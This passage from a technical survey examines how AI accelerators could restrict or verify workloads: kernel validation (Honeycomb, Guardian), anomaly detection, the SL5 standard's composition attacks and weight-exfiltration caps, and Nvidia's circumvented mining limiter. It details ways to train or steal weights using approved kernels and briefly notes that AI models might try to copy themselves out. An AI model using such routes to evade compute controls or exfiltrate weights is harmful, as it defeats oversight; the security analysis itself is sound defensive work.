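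An access that passes is safe in every run. The validator can also reject safe kernels, which is how it avoids the limit set by Rice's theorem. If it cannot prove an access is safe, the developer has to rewrite the code or add a run-time check that tests the address before use.

### A kernel that fills an array

Mai and colleagues give the example of a kernel that fills an array with a single value. It uses 128 blocks of 256 threads, and each thread writes four bytes. Thread *t* of block *b* writes to this address:

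base + 4 × (256*b* + *t*)

Here, base is the address where the array starts. The highest values of *b* and *t* are 127 and 255, so the last write goes to base + 131,068. The private region starts at address zero, so the validator only has to check the upper end.

The program supplies the base address at launch, so the validator needs a precondition, which is a stated limit on an argument. Here, the base must be at least 131,076 bytes below the top of the private region. The last write then starts at least eight bytes below the top, leaving room for its four bytes.

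The formula is harder to recognise in the compiled kernel, which has 17 instructions. The compiler replaced the multiplication by four with a bit shift and split the final addition into two instructions. The kernel loads the block size of 256 from memory, so the number does not appear in the code. The validator can still treat the block size as a constant because no kernel can change that part of memory.

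The proof would fail if a program launched 129 blocks, because the last write would go to base + 132,092, which could be about a kilobyte beyond the private region. Honeycomb therefore has to check every launch as well as every kernel.

### The two security monitors

Each program runs in its own virtual machine, which the host processor protects as a TEE. A security monitor in that virtual machine runs at a higher privilege level than the operating system, so the program cannot alter it. When the program loads a kernel, the monitor validates it, copies it to protected memory and records its preconditions. At each launch, the monitor checks the arguments against those preconditions. Only the monitor can write to the command queue, so it can refuse the launch with 129 blocks.

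A second monitor sits beneath the GPU driver and intercepts its communication with the GPU. It records which program owns each page of GPU memory and prevents the driver from mapping one program's private page into another program's memory. This stops a hostile driver from redirecting a validated address to another program's data.

The second monitor also makes the driver start the GPU in the correct sequence. Mai and colleagues found no public specification of that sequence, so they recorded a normal start-up and studied the driver's source code. In the process they found five security bugs in AMD's Linux driver, which its developers confirmed and fixed.

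This design also prevents the host from running forbidden code that it uploaded as weights and had an approved kernel unscramble. The unscrambled code would be in the private region. No validated kernel could jump to it, and the program could not launch it without submitting it to the validator.

However, an owner could still start the server without Honeycomb. Mai and colleagues also had trouble connecting the GPU to a TEE, so their prototype ran the driver's virtual machine without that protection.

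### Performance and developer effort

Mai and colleagues tested 23 applications on an AMD RX6900XT. Running times ranged from 11% shorter to 27% longer than on an ordinary system. Some programs ran faster because Honeycomb uses a simpler driver. Inference with the language model BERT took 2% longer, and training a GPT model with NanoGPT, a small training program, took no longer. Both spend most of their time on matrix multiplications, which passed validation without run-time checks.

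Validation took at most about 30 milliseconds per kernel and 162 milliseconds for all of NanoGPT's kernels. Validation runs only when a program loads its kernels. Since `torch.compile` often takes seconds, validating its output should add little delay.

The delay added to each launch is more serious. Launching an empty kernel took 25 microseconds with Honeycomb and 13 without it. Comparing a GEMM kernel's arguments with its preconditions took only 0.04 microseconds, so nearly all the extra time came from sending the launch through the monitor. This delay is slightly longer than WADJET's and would slow text generation on a fast GPU in the same way.

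Honeycomb's trusted code is about 83,000 lines, roughly one-eighteenth of the 1.5 million lines that Mai and colleagues count for the Linux kernel and its GPU driver. In return, developers have to supply preconditions and sometimes change their GPU kernels.

| Application | Kernels | Memory instructions | Preconditions | Run-time checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (image classification) | 24 | 1,531 | 443 | 0 |
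| BERT inference | 14 | 1,768 | 181 | 0 |
| NanoGPT training | 67 | 7,202 | 1,529 | 44 |
| Canny (edge detection) | 4 | 55 | 18 | 0 |
| 19 scientific benchmarks | 40 | 776 | 283 | 63 |

Each GEMM kernel needs 30 preconditions, but most are routine, such as requiring the whole matrix to be in the private region. Mai and colleagues wrote a script to generate them. Getting PyTorch to load the validated kernels was harder, and they eventually modified the software underneath it instead.

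Most of the kernels that the validator could not analyze use one array to index another, as in `a[b[i]]`. The address depends on the contents of `b`, which the validator does not track. Nine of the scientific benchmarks use similar lookups, as do the sorting kernels in NanoGPT. Sorting takes less than 0.02% of NanoGPT's running time, so the checks hardly affect its performance. In one scientific benchmark, checks in an inner loop added 19% overhead, but moving the check responsible to the outer loop removed it. Mixture-of-experts models also use lookups to route tokens, so their kernels would probably need more checks than BERT's.

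Compiler optimisations caused other failures. In one benchmark, the compiler reduced the expression −1 − *x* to a single instruction that flips every bit of *x*. The validator could not express this as a formula, so the developers had to rewrite the source code.

Nvidia's partly undocumented machine code would be harder to validate. *WarpGuard* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) analysed 77 Nvidia GPU binaries and classified 51,621 instructions that affect control flow. It could not check some indirect branches because the binaries did not contain enough information about their destinations. A strict gate could reject binaries with such branches. But WarpGuard is designed for vulnerable rather than malicious code, so its results do not show how well the analysis would work on a kernel written to evade it.

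### Guardian: changing the kernel so that it stays in bounds

*Guardian* (Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need for a proof by modifying every kernel. It lets several programs share an Nvidia GPU and gives each one a continuous block of memory. It edits each kernel's PTX code to add two instructions before most reads and writes.

Suppose a program's block covers the 16 MB from 0x7fa2d0000000 to 0x7fa2d0ffffff. If its kernel tries to write to 0x7fa1d0000040, which belongs to another program, the added instructions keep the last six hex digits and replace the rest with the leading digits of the program's own block. The write goes to 0x7fa2d0000040, so the kernel may corrupt its own program's data but cannot reach another program's.

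This works for lookups such as `a[b[i]]` without preconditions. Pavlidakis and colleagues applied it to 27,987 PyTorch kernels and to closed libraries such as cuBLAS, which contain PTX as well as machine code. The average overhead for machine-learning programs was 9%, including the time spent intercepting calls to the GPU. A version that detected bad addresses instead of redirecting them took about 1.7 times as long as unprotected execution.

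An admission gate that used Guardian would have to refuse kernels supplied only as machine code. It would also have to trust Nvidia's compiler, which compiles the PTX after Guardian edits it. Guardian's edits would invalidate the developer's signature, so the gate would have to check the signature before the edits or sign the result itself.

### ShadowScope: comparing a kernel with its past behaviour

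An approved kernel can do something unexpected if it has a memory bug. Researchers have used such bugs to make GPU kernels run code of an attacker's choice. An owner could therefore get around a gate that checks only hashes by feeding crafted data to an approved kernel with such a bug.

*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) looks for this kind of change while a kernel runs. It first records a trusted run using the GPU's performance counters, which count events such as executed instructions and memory accesses. It then compares later runs with that recording and raises an alarm after four mismatches in a row. Small marker kernels show where each kernel starts and ends.

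On an Nvidia V100, the software version detected an average of 96% of buffer-overflow attacks and raised false alarms in 9% of normal runs. It performed worst on very short kernels, for which the counters provided fewer than 20 readings. Almusaddar and colleagues also designed a hardware version that takes readings more often and can stop a suspicious kernel. It slowed programs by an average of 4.6%, but that figure comes from a simulation of a much older and smaller GPU.

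ShadowScope could supplement an allowlist but would not replace one, because it needs a trusted recording of every kernel. It also assumes the attacker cannot alter the counters, which would be hard to guarantee if the attacker owns the machine.

### Why safe kernels do not imply a permitted workload

Honeycomb accepted both BERT inference and NanoGPT training, which is correct for its purpose because neither program interferes with anyone else's memory. The same result would be a failure for a gate meant to allow inference and block training.

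A stricter check of each kernel would not solve the problem. At its simplest, training updates a model's weights by subtracting a small multiple of another array, the gradient. A kernel that adds a multiple of one array to another can do this, and language models use the same operation during inference to add a layer's output to its input. Whether the operation is part of training depends on where the arrays came from and what happens to the result, neither of which is a property of the kernel.

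A gate could check some properties that are more informative than memory safety, though they don't identify training. One is the amount of work in a launch. Honeycomb's validator already uses the limits on each index, and multiplying together the number of values each index can take gives the number of times an instruction can run. In the array example, this is 128 × 256, or 32,768 writes. A gate could count arithmetic operations the same way and refuse any kernel whose loops have no provable limit, so that no single launch could do an unlimited amount of work.

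A gate could also lock a model's weights by checking their hash when the host uploads them, then putting them in memory that kernels can read but not change. This would suit a service that is supposed to run one approved model. The owner could still copy the weights to private memory and train the copy, so the gate would also have to control which copy each kernel launch uses.

*SentryWard* (2026), a method for verifying complex GPU kernels, derives a formula for a kernel's outputs in terms of its inputs, for fixed tensor sizes. A gate could use the formula to confirm that a kernel declared as a matrix multiplication is one. The compute graphs in the flexHEG proposal would then depend less on human reviewers, although each new set of sizes might need another proof.

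Another system named WarpGuard (*WarpGuard*, 2026), unrelated to Santos-Grueiro's, checks how kernels fit into a larger program. It gives a verifier a record of the host program's execution, its kernel launches and the path taken inside each kernel. The verifier checks that every launch came from a point in the host program that may launch that kernel. This could show that the kernels ran as part of an approved program, but someone would first have to decide whether to approve that program.

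Researchers who want to detect training itself mostly measure the whole workload. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings from Nvidia GPUs every second, including power use, temperature and memory use. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy overall, but only 43% to 87% on the hardest disguised workloads that were new to it. The method also needs hardware that stops the owner from falsifying the readings.

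Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured a GPU's electric current with an external sensor. The system learned the pattern of permitted work and flagged departures from it. It detected all 188 periods of training that alternated with declared inference, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, but at that rate 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,000 false alarms per hour. A gate that stopped a job at every alarm would be unusable at that scale, so an alarm would have to trigger a closer check instead.

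## The SL5 security standard and the problem of combining approved kernels

Honeycomb can prove that every kernel stays within its permitted memory, but a host can still assemble a forbidden workload by choosing the order in which it launches safe kernels. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires the accelerators that handle an AI company's most valuable models to verify a signature on all the code they run. It adds that signatures are not enough, because an attacker could combine signed operations to steal a model.

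The standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. Contributors include the heads or deputy heads of security at OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Dalrymple, who originated the flexHEG concept. The March 2026 text, version 0.1, focuses on measures that take years to prepare, so that AI companies could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they decide to.

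The main threat is theft of model weights by the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues describe an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They also consider AI models that try to copy themselves out, but this version of the standard has no measures specific to that threat.

Here the accelerators' owner wants the gate to work. The AI company is the approval authority, and the adversary is an intruder who has taken over the host. This is easier than holding an owner to a limit on its own training, but combined kernels pose the same technical problem in both cases.

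### Signed code in a weight enclave

Under the standard, a company keeps its most sensitive weights in weight enclaves. These are isolated networks, each in a single building, that contain only the software needed to train, run, fine-tune or study the models. Control SI-7(15) is based on a NIST control that requires an organisation to authenticate chosen software before installing it. The SL5 version covers all code on the enclave's accelerators, including "operator binaries", which are compiled kernels for operations such as matrix multiplication. The accelerator itself must check the code's signatures, because an attacker may control the host.

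Suppose the approved kernels include one that adds two matrices. An attacker on the host launches it with a layer's weights as one input and a matrix of zeros as the other, and sets the buffer for the model's answers as the destination. The next routine copy of answers to the host contains the weights. Every operation has a valid signature, and the addition kernel does what its reviewers expected.

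Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and require companies to prevent it. They suggest that the accelerator's firmware could verify that operations run in an approved sequence, or that the company could allow only fused kernels, each of which performs many operations in a single launch. Reviewers would have to verify that the fused kernels do not leak data "individually or through composition". According to the standard, current commercial accelerators have no mechanism against these attacks, and it is an open question whether either method is feasible for the work that companies do in an enclave.

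### Why a short allowlist can permit any computation

A similar problem arose when operating systems began to prevent programs from executing injected code. Under a protection called W⊕X, a program can write to an area of memory or execute code from it, but not both. Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues, in *Return-Oriented Programming*, showed that an attacker can get around this by reusing code that is already there. The attacker exploits a bug to take control of what the program runs next, then chains together short pieces of its existing code. On two very different kinds of processor, Roemer and colleagues found enough pieces in the standard C library to perform any computation. They also wrote a compiler that translates ordinary-looking programs into such chains.

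These attacks jump into the middle of existing functions, which a gated host could not do if every launch had to start at the beginning of an approved kernel. But Tran, Etheridge and colleagues showed in *On the Expressiveness of Return-into-libc Attacks* (2011) that chains of whole library functions can also perform any computation. An approved kernel resembles one of those functions. The host is also in a stronger position than the attacker in either paper. It needs no bug, because its normal job is to choose which kernel runs next, with which arguments and how many times.

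Removing a few suspicious kernels from the allowlist may therefore achieve little, because the kernels that a neural network needs can still do a great deal in combination.

### Building logic from addition and ReLU

Many neural networks use ReLU (rectified linear unit), an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose an allowlist contains only a ReLU kernel and a kernel that adds arrays after multiplying each by a chosen constant. These two can compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1:

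XOR(x, y) = relu(x + y) − 2 × relu(x + y − 1)

| x | y | relu(x + y) | relu(x + y − 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

*Goodfellow Deep Learning* (Ma, 2025) recaps the textbook version of this example. Addition and scaling alone cannot produce XOR, because they can only compute linear functions. Combining them with ReLU, which is nonlinear, makes XOR possible.

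The fourth column of the table is the logical AND of the two bits, and 1 − x is NOT. Any digital circuit can be built from AND and NOT, so given enough time, a host with these two kernels can run any computation that fits in the accelerator's memory without any single launch looking unusual.

The host's main difficulty is time. Adding two bits and a carry takes two XORs, whose internal AND values also provide the next carry, for a total of 13 arithmetic operations. Adding two 32-bit numbers repeats this 32 times, so it takes 416 operations instead of the single instruction a GPU would normally use. At that rate, 100,000 accelerators would do the work of about 240, and less in practice because each step would also read its inputs from memory and write its result back.

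More elaborate constructions can be even slower. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (Liang, Sha and colleagues, 2024) describes a 23-layer network that uses only matrix multiplication, addition and ReLU. Each pass executes one instruction of a simple computer, and feeding the output back in executes the next. The computer's only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different part of the program if the result is zero or negative, which is enough to write any program. The work per pass is proportional to n log n, where n is the number of bits in the computer's state. With 128 kilobytes of state, an instruction would take on the order of 20 million operations, ignoring constant factors.

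A slowdown like this can make it pointless to evade a limit on computing power. It protects much less against theft, because the attacker in the earlier example needed only one addition to expose a layer's weights. A gate in a weight enclave therefore has to prevent even extremely inefficient composition attacks.

### Training with a matrix-multiplication kernel

Some forbidden computations can be run with approved kernels without slow emulation. For example, a list of kernels approved only for inference will usually include GEMM, which computes C ← αAB + βC, and training a network consists mostly of the same operation.

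Suppose a layer multiplies its input X by its weights W. Training compares the network's answer with the correct one, then calculates the gradient G, which measures how the error would change with each of the layer's outputs. The layer then needs three multiplications, where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of each correction, and ᵀ means that a matrix's rows and columns are swapped.

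| Step | Calculation | A | B | C | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute the output | Y ← XW | X | W | Y | 1 | 0 |
| Pass the error to the previous layer | E ← GWᵀ | G | Wᵀ | E | 1 | 0 |
| Update the weights | W ← W − ηXᵀG | Xᵀ | G | W | −η | 1 |

Inference uses only the first step. The weight update is a single GEMM call with α = −η and β = 1, so it needs no special kernel.

For example, a layer with weights 0.3 and 0.1 that receives the inputs 1 and 2 outputs 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the correct answer is 0, a common measure of error gives G = 0.5. With η = 0.1, the update subtracts 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05 from the first weight and 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1 from the second. The weights become 0.25 and 0, and the output falls to 0.25, so one call to an approved kernel has halved the error.

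A gate could refuse GEMM calls with β = 1, but the host could then write XᵀG to a separate buffer and subtract it from the weights with an addition kernel. That would require one extra launch per layer.

Training also needs some smaller calculations, but a language model's inference kernels cover much of this work. For instance, the usual gradient at the final layer takes one subtraction, the model's predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. The host would lack the specialised kernels developers use for the backward pass through attention. It could build this calculation from GEMMs and other simple kernels, but would move more data through memory.

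The three multiplications for each layer are the same ones a dedicated training program performs, so most of the work requires no extra arithmetic. The missing kernels would slow training somewhat, but probably by far less than a factor of 400. An allowlist that includes general GEMM is therefore a poor way to permit inference while blocking training, though it might effectively block a workload that has little in common with a neural network.

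### Approving a sequence of operations

Roemer and colleagues recommend defending against code reuse with control-flow integrity, which confines a program to the paths its author intended. Sequence verification does much the same for an accelerator, because the host can no longer control which approved kernel runs next.

A working example exists on Huawei's Ascend 910A, a data-centre AI chip. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *ASCEND-CC*, modified its firmware to protect a model and its users' data from the host. The work involves a model provider, who owns the weights, and a data provider, who sends prompts. Each shares a secret key with the accelerator. The check has five steps:

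1. On a trusted machine, the model provider encrypts the weights and kernels and computes a tag over the kernels in the order the model uses them.
2. The host copies the encrypted model to the accelerator and fills a queue with tasks. Each task gives the address of the kernel it will run.
3. The data provider computes tags over the list of addresses and the model provider's tag.
4. When the host asks to start, the firmware removes the host's access to the model's memory and the task queue.
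5. The firmware compares the queued addresses with the tagged list, then decrypts the kernels and checks their contents and order. It decrypts the weights only if everything matches.

The host therefore cannot add, remove or reorder kernels, or change the queue after the check. The firmware examines the list before the run instead of stopping at every launch, so the delay is small. For Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, Dhar and colleagues generally measured less than 0.1% extra inference time, including the time for encryption. A model with 125 million parameters took 0.91% longer with an input of about 2,000 tokens, but 16% longer with 50 tokens, because the fixed overhead was large compared with such a short job.

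The tags cover the kernels' contents, order and addresses, but not the data addresses that each task uses. Separate rules protect the data from the host. For example, the host can copy out only the memory reserved for the model's output, and only after the accelerator has encrypted it with the data provider's key. This design suits confidentiality, but a gate meant to block training would also have to approve the kernels' arguments, because the same GEMM in the same position could write to the output memory or to the weights.

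The model provider also decides which sequence is valid. If the gate is meant to restrict the provider, an independent authority would have to issue the tags. It would also need to limit repetition, as WADJET's single-use approvals do.

Sequence verification takes away little flexibility when a service runs the same model all day. PyTorch can deliver a model to the Ascend chip as a complete graph, which provides a list of operations to check. It can also send each operation as soon as the program reaches it, which researchers often rely on when they experiment, but then there is no complete sequence to approve. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal calculations, is especially hard to verify this way because researchers keep changing which values they read and alter. Under the SL5 standard, they are expected to do this work inside the enclave, where the restrictions would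 apply.

### Fusing a model into one kernel

A fused kernel leaves the host fewer choices. In ordinary inference, the host supplies a destination for every matrix multiplication. A kernel that performs a model's whole forward pass can fix those destinations in its code, so the host supplies only an input and a place for the output. The host then has no separate matrix multiplication to call with the weights as the destination.

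According to Thiergart and colleagues, a company could adopt fused kernels without waiting for an accelerator's manufacturer to add sequence verification, but it would have to write more complicated software. It would need a new approved kernel whenever developers changed the model's structure, and separate kernels for training and fine-tuning. Large models run across many accelerators, so their fused kernels would have to include the communication between chips or divide the model into several pieces.

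A design for Graphcore's AI accelerator, the IPU, comes close to this approach. Dhar and colleagues describe how a specialised compiler turns the whole model into an encrypted and authenticated binary, which goes to the device without intervention from the host. The design can therefore protect a model from the host even if the host has no TEE. However, it requires extensive hardware changes and doesn't support interactive work. Dhar and colleagues, who propose a competing design, consider it impractical for large real-world models.

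Several fused kernels can still be dangerous together, even if each is harmless alone. One might save a model's internal state to a buffer so that a later request can resume from it. Another might return a buffer's contents to the user. If the host gave both kernels the same buffer, the second would leak the saved state.

Reviewers can prevent this without testing every possible order of kernels by choosing a rule that every kernel must preserve, such as "secret data stays in secret memory unless the accelerator encrypts it". If each kernel preserves the rule from any permitted starting state, every sequence does too. Honeycomb's memory protection works this way. "No training" is much harder to express as such a rule, because memory accesses alone don't reveal whether a workload is training.

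The contents of the weights also matter. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) describes how to build transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that execute programs written in their input. The input also contains the program's data, and each output becomes the next input, while the transformer's own weights never change. Nine layers are enough for a general-purpose computer, and a 13-layer version can train a small neural network whose weights are part of the input.

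A gate that approved a fused transformer kernel but let the owner supply any weights could therefore admit arbitrary programs as data. This is less worrying if the authority also approves the weights. Giannou and colleagues chose their weights by hand and note that their method has nothing in common with how developers train real language models, so their result does not show that someone could program an ordinary model this way. The emulation would also be very inefficient.

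### Fixed shapes and read-only weights

A gate could allow general GEMM but, like WADJET, only with approved matrix sizes. This helps limit total operations but only weakly distinguishes training from inference, because the two often use the same sizes.

Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs and 14,336 outputs. To process a prompt of 4,096 tokens, the accelerator multiplies a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by a 4,096 × 14,336 matrix. To update the weights using the same number of tokens, it multiplies matrices of the same sizes, the transposed inputs Xᵀ and the output gradients G. A gate that allows the matrix sizes needed to process the prompt therefore also allows those needed for the update.

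The authority could permit only shorter prompts, but the host could split a large multiplication into permitted pieces or fill unused rows with zeros. Permitting only very small pieces could make training much slower, because the accelerator would spend most of its time moving data. The restriction would also slow legitimate work, since a service that had to pad a 100-token prompt to 512 tokens would waste about four-fifths of the layer's arithmetic. Programs that use CUDA graphs usually fix their tensor shapes already, so an authority could often take its list of permitted shapes from them.

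Read-only weights would block the update W ← W − ηXᵀG, but the owner could still train a copy, and might not need a full one. A common fine-tuning method leaves W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, P and Q, so that the layer computes XW + XPQ. If W is 4,096 × 4,096 and the thin matrices are 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096, the owner trains only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the size of W.

A stricter gate could require B, the second matrix in every GEMM, to come from read-only memory that contains approved weights. That would allow XW but block both XᵀG and the adapter, since G, P and Q are not approved weights. It would also block attention, which multiplies matrices that the model has just computed. The authority could allow those multiplications only in a fused attention kernel, which applies the softmax function between them. This would remove the simplest route to training, but not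 necessarily every practical one. Softmax is almost linear when its inputs differ only slightly, so a host might be able to use the attention kernel to approximate an ordinary matrix multiplication, with some loss of precision.

Such a gate would suit a site that only runs finished models. It would rule out fine-tuning and many experiments, and customers would need approval even for each small adapter they use. Honeycomb's read-only region and ASCEND-CC's memory lock are parts of such a gate, but neither limits which matrices a GEMM may treat as weights.

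### Limiting what leaves the enclave

The SL5 standard has a further defense that works even if an attacker finds an unexpected combination of kernels. Control SC-7(10) requires hardware to cap the rate at which data can leave a weight enclave, so an attacker who extracts the weights from an accelerator would still have to get them out through this rate-limited link.

Suppose a model's weights take up 1 terabyte and the cap is 10 kilobytes per second. An attacker who used the entire link unnoticed would still need about 3.2 years to send out the weights. With a cap of 1 megabyte per second, it would take less than 12 days. Thiergart and colleagues leave the limit open because it depends on the model's size and on how long a company needs to resist an attack.

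The cap also restricts legitimate output. At roughly four bytes of text per token, 10 kilobytes per second allows about 2,500 tokens per second for the whole enclave. This could be enough for a small internal research group, but not for a popular chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues suggest discarding a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave, or sending out a high-level plan for a less sensitive model to execute. They expect the first companies that need SL5 to use their best models mainly for automated AI research, which would make a low limit easier to accept.

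The method depends on the model being much larger than the output people need from it. It does little to protect a small secret, such as an idea for a new training method, which might fit in a few kilobytes. The standard cites no working implementation of the cap, although limiting a link's speed is much simpler than deciding what a sequence of kernels computes.

An output cap also does little to enforce a limit on training, because an owner can train a forbidden model inside the enclave, leave it there and use it through the same narrow link.

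## Nvidia's mining limiter: a workload restriction that was bypassed

Unlike most of the systems described so far, Nvidia's mining limiter faced a great many owners determined to defeat it. From February 2021 until October 2022, it slowed many of the company's consumer graphics cards when they mined Ethereum, then the second most valuable cryptocurrency. Games and most other work ran at full speed.

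At the time, Ethereum paid miners to run a hash function repeatedly until they found an output that met a target, a task GPUs did well. A miner's expected income was proportional to their hash rate, usually given in millions of hashes per second (MH/s). Smith and Cutress (2021), in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, reported that miners could earn about $15 a day from one RTX 3090 and bought cards by the pallet, which left few for gamers.

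On 18 February 2021, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum at about half speed. The announcement, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), also introduced CMP, a separate line of cards for miners that could not drive a display. These were a poor substitute for unrestricted gaming cards, partly because miners couldn't resell them to gamers. They were also slower and less efficient. The fastest of the first four mined at 86 MH/s using 320 watts, while an unrestricted RTX 3080 reached 98 MH/s using 224 watts.

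### How the limiter recognised mining

Nvidia disclosed little about the method. Wuebbling says only that the driver detects "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, explains that this was feasible because the algorithm behaves very differently from games and even from other computing work. Its speed depends on memory bandwidth, and almost all of its memory accesses go to random locations. Smith had not seen the limiter slow any other workload on an RTX 3060. The driver also checked the width of the card's PCIe link, probably because mining rigs often attach many cards to one computer through narrow links.

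Unlike an allowlist, the limiter let a card run everything at full speed unless the driver detected that the workload was mining. An allowlist would have been impractical on a gaming card because thousands of developers write shaders for games, and the driver compiles many of those shaders on the player's machine.

### The link between driver, firmware and chip

Smith and Cutress doubted that a restriction in the driver would last. Miners would have to alter only one driver, and every RTX 3060 owner could then use the altered copy.

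Nvidia replied that the limiter did not depend on the driver alone. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, the company first claimed that nobody could hack the software to remove the limiter. It then said more narrowly that "end users cannot remove the hash limiter from the driver", and credited a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the BIOS (or vBIOS), the firmware stored on the card that starts it up. Nvidia did not explain the handshake further, but the protection included signature checks on the driver and the BIOS, so an altered copy of either should not have worked.

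The restriction could not reach cards that Nvidia had already sold. Their owners had drivers without the limiter and could simply keep using them.

### The driver that Nvidia signed by mistake

The Block's *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter* found no miner or pool operator who had seen a working method for cracking the limiter, although several publications reported in March 2021 that Chinese miners had done so. Nvidia caused the limiter's first real failure.

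That month, Nvidia released driver 470.05 to developers and to members of Microsoft's Windows testing programme. The driver contained code meant for internal use that switched off the limiter in some configurations. Notebookcheck reported that the RTX 3060's hash rate rose from 25 MH/s to between 45 and 50 MH/s.

The signature checks did not help because the driver was a genuine Nvidia release with a valid signature, as Smith (2021) points out in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it, and it had no expiry date. The damage was limited because the driver was for Windows, while most large mining operations used Linux, and because the check on the PCIe link still worked.

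Nvidia responded by changing the hardware it had not yet sold. In May 2021, it began shipping revised RTX 3060 cards and added the limiter to new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* introduced the label "Lite Hash Rate" (LHR) for the last three models. Nvidia left the RTX 3090 unrestricted because its high price made it less popular with miners.

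Firmware on the new 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards required driver version 466.71 or later, a form of rollback protection. However, the mistaken driver had a higher number, 470.05, so a minimum-version check would not have excluded it. An approval authority must be able to withdraw a single bad release as well as set a minimum version, and the withdrawal must reach gates already in use.

### How mining software recovered the lost speed

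By August 2021, miners no longer needed a special driver. The program NBMiner ran restricted cards at up to 70% of their full speed, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's mining limiter hacked*. It worked with Nvidia's latest drivers on Windows and Linux, so the protection against altered drivers did not stop it. TechRadar described NBMiner as a workaround that raised mining efficiency but left the limiter in place. NiceHash, a large mining platform, also announced a way to reach 70% that month.

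Some miners instead mined Ethereum and another cryptocurrency at the same time. The limiter affected Ethereum and a few similar coins, so mining a second coin could use the capacity the limiter left idle.

On 7 May 2022, NiceHash announced that its software could restore full speed on most LHR cards. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022) reports that others independently verified this. KitGuru also lists the rates NiceHash told users to expect, which match the figures Smith and Cutress gave for the original, unrestricted cards.

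| Card | Unrestricted version | LHR version with NiceHash's software |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 Ti | 60 MH/s | about 60 MH/s |
| RTX 3070 | 62 MH/s | about 60 MH/s |
| RTX 3080 (10 GB) | 98 MH/s | about 98 MH/s |

The first version ran only on Windows and did not work on the RTX 3050 or the 12 GB RTX 3080, which had a newer limiter. On 19 May, NiceHash released software that recovered 90% of those cards' speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

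### The 2022 theft and the stolen certificates

In late February 2022, the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen more than a terabyte of data from Nvidia, including schematics and the source code for drivers and firmware. The group made the unusual ransom demand that Nvidia remove the limiter, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations* (2022). On 1 March, Lapsus$ also demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open source. Nvidia did not remove the limiter, and the group published some of the data.

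The published files included two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software, and criminals soon used them to sign malware. *Malware now using stolen NVIDIA code signing certificates* (Dissent, 2022) relays a report that the signed files included backdoors and Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but older Windows systems would still load code signed with them into the operating system's core, as *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* explains.

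Windows used these certificates to decide whether to trust software, and the reported abuse involved malware rather than the limiter. NiceHash's full unlock came about ten weeks after the theft, but the timing alone doesn't show that the stolen files helped. Even so, a thief who obtained an admission gate's signing key could approve any kernel or firmware, and the gate couldn't distinguish those approvals from legitimate ones. The key would need much stronger protection than an ordinary company network provides. The gate would also need to stop accepting old keys, which some Windows systems failed to do.

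### The end of the limiter and its effect on miners

Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022. About a month later, Nvidia released driver 522.25, which lifted the limit. In *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022), PC Gamer tested the driver on an RTX 3080 Ti with Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency with a nearly identical algorithm. The hash rate rose from 75 to over 103 MH/s.

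It is hard to know how well the limiter worked in the meantime. NiceHash and Nvidia gave differing assessments, and both had an interest in the answer. NiceHash claimed that it "did not discourage miners at all", in a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *Miners say Nvidia's cryptocurrency limiter hasn't deterred them from buying GPUs*. ForkLog reported that Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, considered LHR cards the most effective step against the shortage of cards for gamers.

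Nvidia's sales figures don't show whether miners went back to gaming cards once the limiter was bypassed. Revenue from CMP cards fell from $266 million to $105 million and then $24 million in successive quarters, according to ForkLog and NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*. The first drop came as mining software was recovering 70% of LHR cards' speed, so some miners may have switched back, but miners may also have wanted fewer cards of any kind. Nvidia said it had "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand for its GPUs. The limiter slowed a card without reporting anything, so the company could not count the cards that were mining or the owners who had bypassed the limiter.

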